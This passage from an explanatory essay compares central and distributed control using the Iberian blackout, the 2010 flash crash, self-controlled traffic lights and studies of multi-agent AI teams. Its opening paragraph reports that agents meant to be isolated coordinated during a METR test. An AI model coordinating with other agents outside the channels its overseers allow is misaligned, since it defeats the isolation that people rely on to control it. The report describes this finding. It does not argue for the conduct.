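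The next month the SEC approved a rule requiring every American exchange to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Such a rule needs a full list of the places where a network's parts can interact. That list may be hard to draw up for AI agents. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents meant to be isolated had coordinated during a test.

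### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power in about a minute and a half. The failure involved central control that acted too slowly and local equipment that acted too fast. A panel of 49 experts from Europe's grid operators and regulators investigated and published its findings in March 2026 as ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report*.

Voltage varies from place to place across a connected grid, whereas frequency is nearly the same throughout. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage around it, so the voltage rises if that equipment disconnects.

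In the half hour before the blackout, power on the grid swung back and forth in two separate episodes. Operators in Spain and France calmed these oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines inside Spain. The measures worked, but they left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. It was still within Spain's limits at 12:32. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the sequence that followed:

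| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise quickly; large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts around this time |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with the loss of 355 megawatts |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, with the loss of 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several regions disconnect, with the loss of 928 megawatts |
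| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France fails and the system collapses |

Each plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss pushed the voltage higher, which disconnected other plants. Including smaller losses, the network lost more than 2.5 gigawatts of generation in 78 seconds.

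Central voltage control was part of the problem. Spain's grid operator had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but its staff switched them by hand. They had disconnected some when the voltage dipped during the oscillations. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, and the staff had no time to connect the rest. The first large disconnection of generation came 57 seconds after the voltage began to climb, and the other two came within the next 21 seconds.

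Spain's rules also left little room for error. Most of Europe keeps the voltage on the main grid at or below 420 kilovolts, while Spain allowed it to reach 435 at times. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. The margin between the highest allowed voltage and the level at which many generators could disconnect was therefore 5 kilovolts at most, whereas a limit of 420 would have left at least 15.

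Local rules and settings also contributed to the failure. Spanish regulations had renewable plants absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. If a plant absorbed 0.2 megavars of reactive power for every megawatt it produced, cutting its output by 500 megawatts would remove 100 megavars of absorption, just when the grid needed more. Plants that followed this rule therefore made the problem worse. Others broke the rules or used settings that didn't suit the grid. Some had protective devices that disconnected them before the voltage reached the required threshold, or disconnected them instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Small rooftop installations disconnected as well, and neither the national operator nor the local ones could see or control most of them.

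Large conventional power stations should have helped hold the voltage down. Some provided the required reactive power less than 75% of the time and faced no financial penalty.

Emergency plans in both countries worked as designed, but they were designed for falling frequency, and this disaster began with high voltage. The plans disconnect customers when the frequency drops, to bring demand back into line with supply. By the time it dropped, the cascade was out of control, and disconnecting customers can raise the voltage further. The panel's simulations suggest that heavier spinning machinery, which slows changes in frequency, wouldn't have kept the peninsula synchronized with the European grid either, but that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

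The companies involved disagree about what to emphasize, and each side's account stresses what the other controlled. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), said its own equipment had worked correctly and that some power stations hadn't absorbed reactive power as they should. Two big generating companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, an American research institute. The review points out that operators carried out more than 100 manual switching actions that morning, which can make it hard to keep track of the grid's condition, and that fewer power stations were scheduled to control voltage than on any other day of 2025. ENTSO-E's panel found fault on both sides and declined to assign blame.

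The panel's reconstruction has gaps. According to WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026), the panel couldn't establish why some generators disconnected, because their owners said they had no fault records. Some clocks were also far enough out of sync to make the exact order of events uncertain.

Restoring power also took both central and local work. Engineers tried to start isolated power stations and build small working grids around them, while bringing in power from France and Morocco. Several of the local attempts failed, including those in Galicia and Andalusia, and those areas had to wait for power from their neighbours. Portugal's grid was fully restored at 12:22 a.m. and Spain's at about 4 a.m. Until then, towns across the peninsula had to manage without traffic lights, and many people had no phone service.

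PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* reports 23 recommendations, 13 of them tied to the root causes. Some would strengthen central control. Grid operators should switch reactors automatically, monitor their reactive power reserves in real time and revise their emergency plans to cover fast voltage changes. Spain should keep to the 420-kilovolt limit. Others would improve local decisions. Generators should respond to the voltage they measure instead of following a fixed ratio, and small solar installations should stay connected through short spikes. Grid operators and generators should also practise emergencies together and have phones that work for 24 hours without the public network.

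These proposals would move some decisions from human operators to local machines, under central rules that somebody has to enforce, so they don't favour either design. The recommendations are voluntary, and the old rules on reactive power show what can happen when ignoring a rule carries no penalty.

### Why disasters give no failure rates

Counting these cases doesn't show which design is safer. Investigators write the reports that make a case worth studying, and they write far more of them about disasters than about networks that work. The count also depends on how common each design is. Suppose a country has 1,000 central networks and 100 distributed ones, and each has a serious failure once in 50 years on average. The country would average 20 central failures a year and two distributed ones, even though the two designs were equally reliable.

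The size of a failure also affects whether the public hears of it. Suppose a city's central traffic computer fails once in ten years and stops all 100 junctions for three hours, a loss of 300 junction-hours. If each junction had its own computer, and each computer failed once in five years and took ten hours to repair, the city would lose 2,000 junction-hours over the same ten years. The central failure would be on the evening news, while most of the local ones would appear only in a repair log. Total hours don't measure all of the harm, though, because an ambulance can drive round one dark junction more easily than a hundred.

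Even within a single network, disasters are only part of the record. At one new file every five minutes, Cloudflare would send out about 105,000 in a year, and it called the November outage its worst since 2019. Spain's grid had repeatedly exceeded its voltage limits without collapsing. A fair study of the blackout would compare 28 April with those other days to identify which weaknesses were present every time and which explain why the grid collapsed on that day. Checking unexpected disconnections in normal conditions, as the panel proposed operators do, would provide some of that evidence.

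Near misses are especially easy to overlook. The 50.2 Hz problem is known because engineers calculated what could happen and a government paid to prevent it. Other networks may have a similar shared threshold that nobody has looked for, or may have had one that somebody quietly corrected.

Individual cases are still good evidence of how a failure can happen. Cloudflare's outage proves that one file can stop a large network. To estimate how likely such failures are, researchers would need records of ordinary operation from networks of both designs, including how many hours they ran and how many people relied on them.

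| Case | What failed | How it spread | What the design expected of people | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Automation System, 1981–1994 | A central plan to build a new system | Changes in requirements forced costly rewrites, and new software relied on untested software | Planners would know controllers' needs in advance | Planners kept changing the requirements and teams skipped tests; controllers carried on with the old system |
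| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | A file too long for the software that read it | Common cause: every machine received the file | Staff would recognise a bad file quickly | Staff suspected an attack, and stopped new files nearly three hours after the first alarm |
| German 50.2 Hz problem, found by 2011 | A shut-off threshold that most inverters shared (no blackout followed) | Common cause, with a possible cascade among other generators | Owners would do nothing | Engineers found the danger, and the government ordered a retrofit that took years |
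| Flash crash, 6 May 2010 | The supply of buyers | Cascade from futures contracts to shares | Buyers would come forward as prices fell | Many withdrew; some returned after the five-second pause |
| Iberian blackout, 28 April 2025 | Central voltage control and local disconnection settings | Cascade: each disconnection raised the voltage and caused others | Operators would switch reactors by hand in time; owners would set protective devices correctly | Operators calmed the oscillations but ran out of time; some owners had the wrong settings |

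## Direct comparisons of the two designs

An experiment can compare the two designs more fairly than a list of disasters can, because researchers can test both on the same streets or tasks. The result still depends on which systems they compare. For example, a distributed design that outperforms fixed signal timings may not outperform a good central optimiser.

### How self-controlled traffic lights work

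Helbing has claimed that self-controlled traffic lights "can dramatically reduce urban congestion" compared with classical central control. The method behind that claim comes from Lämmer and Helbing (2008), in *Self-Control of Traffic Lights and Vehicle Flows in Urban Road Networks*. It imitates two crowds at a narrow doorway. People pass in one direction until the pressure of those waiting on the other side is enough to reverse the flow. At a junction, a controller calculates a similar pressure for each stream of traffic:

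1. It uses recent arrivals to forecast how much green time each stream needs to clear its queue, including cars that will join while the queue is moving.
2. It gives each stream a priority score, which is roughly the number of cars the junction could serve per second by turning to that stream now.
3. It gives the green light to the stream with the highest score, and keeps recalculating.
4. If a stream has waited too long or its queue has grown too large, an override serves that stream first, whatever its score.

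The score for stream $i$ is

$$\pi_i = \frac{\hat{n}_i}{\tau_i^{\text{pen}} + \tau_i + \hat{g}_i}$$

where $\hat{n}_i$ is the number of cars the green light would serve, $\hat{g}_i$ the green time they need, $\tau_i$ the time it takes to change the lights and $\tau_i^{\text{pen}}$ a penalty for having to change back later.

Suppose a side street has the green light and six cars left, which need 12 seconds to clear. Twenty cars are waiting on a two-lane main road and need 20 seconds, and each change of lights takes 5. If the side street finishes first, the 20 cars each wait an extra 12 seconds, or 240 car-seconds. If the lights change now, the six cars each wait 30 seconds, or 180 car-seconds. The main road also has the higher score, at 20/(5 + 5 + 20) = 0.67 compared with 6/12 = 0.5 for the side street. With only eight cars on the main road, its score would be 8/18 = 0.44 and the side street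 would keep its green.

A group of cars travelling together raises its stream's score before it reaches the junction, so the light can turn green in time for the cars to pass without stopping. Green waves can therefore form along a road without anyone planning them.

The override uses a threshold that falls as the wait gets longer:

$$n_i^{\text{crit}} = \bar{Q}_i T \, \frac{T^{\max} - z_i}{T^{\max} - T}$$

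Here $\bar{Q}_i$ is the stream's average arrival rate and $z_i$ is the expected time between one service and the next. The designer chooses $T$, the desired interval between services, and $T^{\max}$, the longest interval allowed. For a side street where three cars arrive each minute, with $T$ set to 120 seconds and $T^{\max}$ to 180, the threshold is six cars when $z_i$ is 120 seconds, three when it is 150 and zero when it is 180. According to TU Dresden (2009), the method needs only these two settings, while earlier methods needed more than twenty.

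When Lämmer and Helbing simulated a single junction, the scores and the override together produced shorter queues than a fixed 120-second cycle at every level of traffic. The scores alone also gave shorter queues in light traffic, but above about 60% of the junction's capacity they gave the side streets too little green time and queues kept growing. The override alone always did worse than the fixed cycle.

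The researchers also showed that good local decisions can produce a bad overall result. They linked two junctions that could each manage their own traffic alone. When each light stayed green until its queue had cleared, the queues grew without limit. Each junction spent long periods showing green to an empty street while the other held back cars that could have used it. With the same traffic, the combined rule kept the queues stable because the override ended those green periods sooner.

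In a simulated network of 81 junctions, self-controlled traffic lights had much shorter queues than lights on a fixed 90-second cycle. But the fixed cycles started at random times relative to one another, whereas an engineer running a central system would normally coordinate them. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about how self-controlled lights compare with central control.

Lämmer and Helbing argue more generally that engineers calculate central plans in advance for average traffic, which never occurs exactly. A local rule that gets 95% of the way to the best result for the actual traffic could do better than a perfect plan for the average. This is a good objection to plans made in advance, but a central computer that updates its plan every few minutes would avoid much of the problem.

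### Dresden, Pittsburgh and Lucerne

In 2010 the same two researchers simulated part of central Dresden with 13 signal-controlled junctions. They compared their method with the signal control the city was using there, which was a more realistic test. In the simulation, waiting times fell by 56% for trams and buses, 36% for pedestrians and 9% for cars and lorries.

Pittsburgh tried a different distributed system, SURTRAC, developed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, on real streets. Each junction groups approaching vehicles, continually updates a plan for the order in which to serve the groups, and sends neighbouring junctions a forecast of the traffic heading their way. In a 2012 trial at nine junctions, travel times fell by about 25% and waiting times by about 40% compared with the city's existing signal timings.

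That is a large improvement for drivers, but it doesn't show how much of it came from making decisions locally, because SURTRAC also introduced live measurements and newer software, which a central system could have used too.

Lucerne wanted its buses to run on time without making everyone else wait longer. The city's short report, *Praxistest Selbst-Steuerung* (Stadt Luzern), explains that a company had developed a self-control method and was looking for a place in Switzerland to test it. Karrer, Bartsch and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Praxistest in Luzern zeigt* that the method clearly improved traffic. Lämmer co-wrote that article, so an outside assessment would carry more weight. Genser, Neuenschwander and Kouvelas (2020) analysed the trial's effects in *Wirkungsanalyse Selbst-Steuerung*, a study from ETH Zürich, but Genser also co-wrote the 2021 article.

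### Central optimisation against local rules

A German project came closer to comparing the two designs directly. *AMONES* (2010) covered tests in Hamburg and Bremerhaven and on a simulated network. The researchers compared signals adjusted using a model of traffic across the whole area with signals that followed each junction's own rules, and compared both with fixed timings.

No method was clearly best at reducing delays or the number of stops. On the real streets, network-wide control tended to do slightly better than local rules, but not consistently through the day. The local rules were conventional, not Lämmer and Helbing's, so the result doesn't refute Helbing's claim. But it gives a city little reason to expect a large gain from changing where decisions are made.

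Self-controlled lights did well in a newer simulation, although it again included no central optimiser for comparison. *Slower but Faster* (Dailisan, Akbarzadeh and Helbing, 2026) simulated a regular grid of 16 junctions and an irregular version of it. It compared fixed 90-second plans, actuated signals, two kinds of self-organising signal and roundabouts. Actuated signals stay green for longer if cars keep arriving, but take no account of other junctions. One of the self-organising methods was a version of Lämmer and Helbing's.

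Each run covered four hours of traffic, with surges that started and stopped every ten minutes. On the regular grid, the self-organising signals caused shorter delays than the actuated ones at up to twice the base level of traffic, and matched them at three times that level. Fixed timings did worst. On the irregular network, the advantage of self-organising signals over actuated ones grew as traffic increased.

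Roundabouts are the most distributed design, because each driver decides when to enter by looking for a gap. They had the shortest delays in every test on the regular grid. With a speed limit of about 40 kilometres an hour, traffic using roundabouts matched the average speed of traffic under actuated signals with a limit of 50. On the irregular network, however, roundabout traffic broke down sharply when average demand reached about 3.1 times the base level. Beyond that point, self-organising signals had the shortest delays.

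Real roundabouts are reaching a similar limit. Dailisan and colleagues report that many in Switzerland now fill up at rush hour, and that Lucerne plans to replace seven. The best design for a junction may depend on how busy it is, and someone with a view of the whole city is well placed to judge that. However, the simulation didn't let drivers change routes to avoid a queue, so it leaves out any trouble this causes.

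Even self-controlled traffic lights serve an objective that somebody chose. In Lämmer and Helbing's simulation, the controller interrupted the main road less often for the side streets when traffic was moderate, because this reduced the average wait. Side-street residents have no more say in that objective than they would in a central controller's.

### Teams of AI agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared designs for AI agents while keeping the instructions, tools and computing budget the same. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, leaving 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design.

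In the simplest design, one agent worked alone. In the independent design, several agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In the central design, a hub agent divided up the work and checked the results. In peer exchange, the agents debated one another's answers until they reached a consensus. The hybrid design had a hub but also let the other agents exchange messages.

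The table shows the percentage change in average success rate relative to a single agent. On financial analysis, for example, a gain of 80.8% means the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Task | Success rate of one agent | Independent agents | Central hub | Peer exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web search | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
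| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Sequential planning | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

Every team did much worse than one agent on planning, where even the hybrid, with the smallest loss among the teams, lost 39.1%. On the sixth benchmark, which used typed computer commands, independent agents gained 1.7% while teams with a hub lost 19.2%.

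The task mattered more than the choice between a hub and peer exchange. In financial analysis, agents could study regulations, company filings and operations at the same time, then combine their findings. In the planning tasks, taken from the game Minecraft, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials into place and make the object. In a team, one agent researched the recipe while another checked materials that everyone could already see, and their messages used up computing budget without making the object any sooner.

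Averaged over all six benchmarks, peer exchange succeeded 47.7% of the time, a single agent 46.6% and a central hub 46.3%. The single agent took about seven turns on average, compared with 26 for peer exchange and 28 for a central hub.

### What the error figures measure

Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a hub. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on records of the agents' activity. When measured by failed tasks, the researchers put the amplification at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. On average, independent agents failed 63% of tasks, while a single agent failed 53%.

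Comparing a hub with independent agents also favors central control, because supporters of distributed design usually want the parts to exchange information, as SURTRAC's junctions do. Agents that exchanged information with their peers had an error amplification figure of 7.8, still higher than the hub's but much closer to it than the independent agents' figure. In the researchers' statistical model, error amplification had no significant effect of its own on success. They think coordination overhead better explains the differences between designs.

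That model predicted success modestly well, explaining about 37% of the variation in results the researchers had held back, or 41% with a different measure of each AI model's ability. A simpler version that used only the AI model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents already explained 36%, so knowing how a team coordinates added little to predictions of its exact success rate. The full model did better at ranking designs, picking the best one for 87% of the held-back combinations, compared with 20% for choosing at random.

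The most reliable finding is that adding agents tends to help little once a single agent can complete about 45% of the tasks. Stronger models could therefore make teams less useful on today's benchmarks, although developers may also assign harder tasks.

The strongest models in the main experiment included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. Kim and colleagues tested their predictions on newer models only for web search, where the predicted success rates were off by an average of 7.7 percentage points. In *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, Banu (2026) derives similar patterns from a mathematical theory and says they agree in direction with published results. This supports the explanation but doesn't replicate the experiment.

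Two of the benchmarks also used only 20 tasks per combination, so a single success rate could be off by about 20 percentage points. Even the researchers' extra tests of team size stopped at nine agents, far fewer than the hundreds that some companies now try to manage through a control plane.

### How a hub can spread an error

A hub that checks everyone's work can also give everyone the same false information. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this by planting one false statement in a group of AI agents and counting how many repeated it or relied on it in each round of messages.

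They then fitted a model similar to those used for epidemics. If an agent receives messages from $k$ others who already accept the error, its chance of accepting it in that round is

$$1 - (1-\beta)^k$$

where $\beta$ is the chance that one such message persuades it. The fitted value was 0.67 for groups with a hub and 0.37 for groups in which agents communicated as peers. One message from a misled hub would therefore persuade an agent 67% of the time, compared with 37% for one message from a misled peer.

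However, peers can receive several such messages at once. If three peers all repeat the error, the chance rises to $1 - 0.63^3$, or 75%. The measured rates did rise more slowly in peer groups, although the lower value of $\beta$ doesn't by itself prove that errors spread more slowly there. Peer exchange therefore gave more time to notice the mistake. It gave almost no protection if nobody noticed, since by the end the error had reached 98.2% of the agents in peer groups and all of those in groups with a hub.

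These results are consistent with Kim and colleagues' findings. Their hub was assigned to check other agents' work, whereas Xie and colleagues tracked an error that was already circulating. A hub can stop a worker's mistake, but any mistake it makes or misses can reach the whole team.

### When a hub is worth the risk

Suppose ten agents each plan one part of a city's traffic diversions for a marathon. Each has a 2% chance of making a mistake, such as sending buses down a closed street, and any mistake spoils the whole plan. If the mistakes are independent and nobody checks for them, the plan fails

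$$1 - 0.98^{10} = 18.3\%$$

of the time. Now add a hub that catches and corrects three mistakes in four. Each part's chance of failure falls to 0.5%, and the plan fails only $1 - 0.995^{10}$, or 4.9%, of the time.

The hub may also ruin the plan by itself, for instance by giving all ten agents the wrong date. If it does this with probability $h$, the plan succeeds with probability $(1-h) \times 0.995^{10}$. When $h$ is above about 14%, the plan is less likely to succeed than it would be without a hub or any checks.

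Peer checking would make the hub harder to justify. If the agents check one another and catch half of the mistakes, the plan fails 9.6% of the time. The hub is then the better choice only if it ruins fewer than 4.9% of plans, or fewer still if it costs more to run.

Assuming that the hub catches three mistakes in four may also be too optimistic. Kim and colleagues found that designs with checking, whether by a hub or by peers, reduced factual errors by an average of 22.7%. If the hub caught only that share, 14.4% of plans would still fail. It would then lose its advantage over unchecked agents if it ruined more than about 4.5% of plans.

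A reliable hub also helps more on larger jobs. With 50 parts instead of ten, 64% of unchecked plans would fail, compared with 22% if the hub caught three mistakes in four. But if the same hub checks the plans of 100 cities, one fault could spoil all 100 on the same day, much as one file disrupted Cloudflare's customers. The average failure rate would be the same as with 100 separate hubs, but cities whose plans all failed at once could not lend one another staff or working plans.

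### The missing experiment

In both agent studies, the hub was an AI model, not a person. A traffic engineer might catch a dangerous diversion that a model would miss, but might also approve one after checking 80 others that day. The studies measured whether agents completed their tasks or accepted an error, but not whose purposes the work served. A team could score well for planning the fastest diversion even if the people who live along it wanted the quietest one.

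A city could test both questions in one trial. It could choose 12 districts, far enough apart that queues in one wouldn't reach another, and run each under three designs. In the first, a central program would update all the signals in a district every few minutes. In the second, the junctions would set their own signals and exchange forecasts. In the third, the junctions would set their own signals within central limits. All three would have the same detectors, computing power and stated goal, and experts in each would get equal time to tune it. Otherwise the trial might only compare a good version of one design with a poor version of another.

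Each district would use each design for four weeks. Three designs can be ordered in six ways, so the city could assign two districts to each order at random. The researchers could then compare the designs within each district, and a change in the weather or the school holidays would be less likely to favour one design. They could leave out data from the first week of each period, when drivers would still be getting used to the change.

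Operators would work ordinary shifts. In some periods they could override the signals, and in others only an AI would check the signals. The researchers would plant the same harmless faults under every design to compare the human and AI checkers.

Before the trial, drivers, bus passengers, pedestrians and residents would write down what they wanted from their streets. The researchers would report results separately for each group. Partway through each period, the council could change the goal from shorter delays to safer crossings. The researchers would measure how long the signals took to follow the new goal, to show how well each design responds to the people entitled to set that goal.

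Researchers could adapt Kim and colleagues' experiment in a similar way. Trained people would act as the hub in half of the runs and handle a full day's workload. Each agent would represent a client whose aims partly conflicted with other clients' aims, and the score would measure how fully each client got what they had asked for.

Neither experiment would reveal much about rare disasters. Even after 300 days without a serious failure, researchers could say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 1% a day. They would need to create such failures in a simulator, for example by cutting the link between the centre and its junctions at rush hour, or by giving every junction the same faulty forecast.
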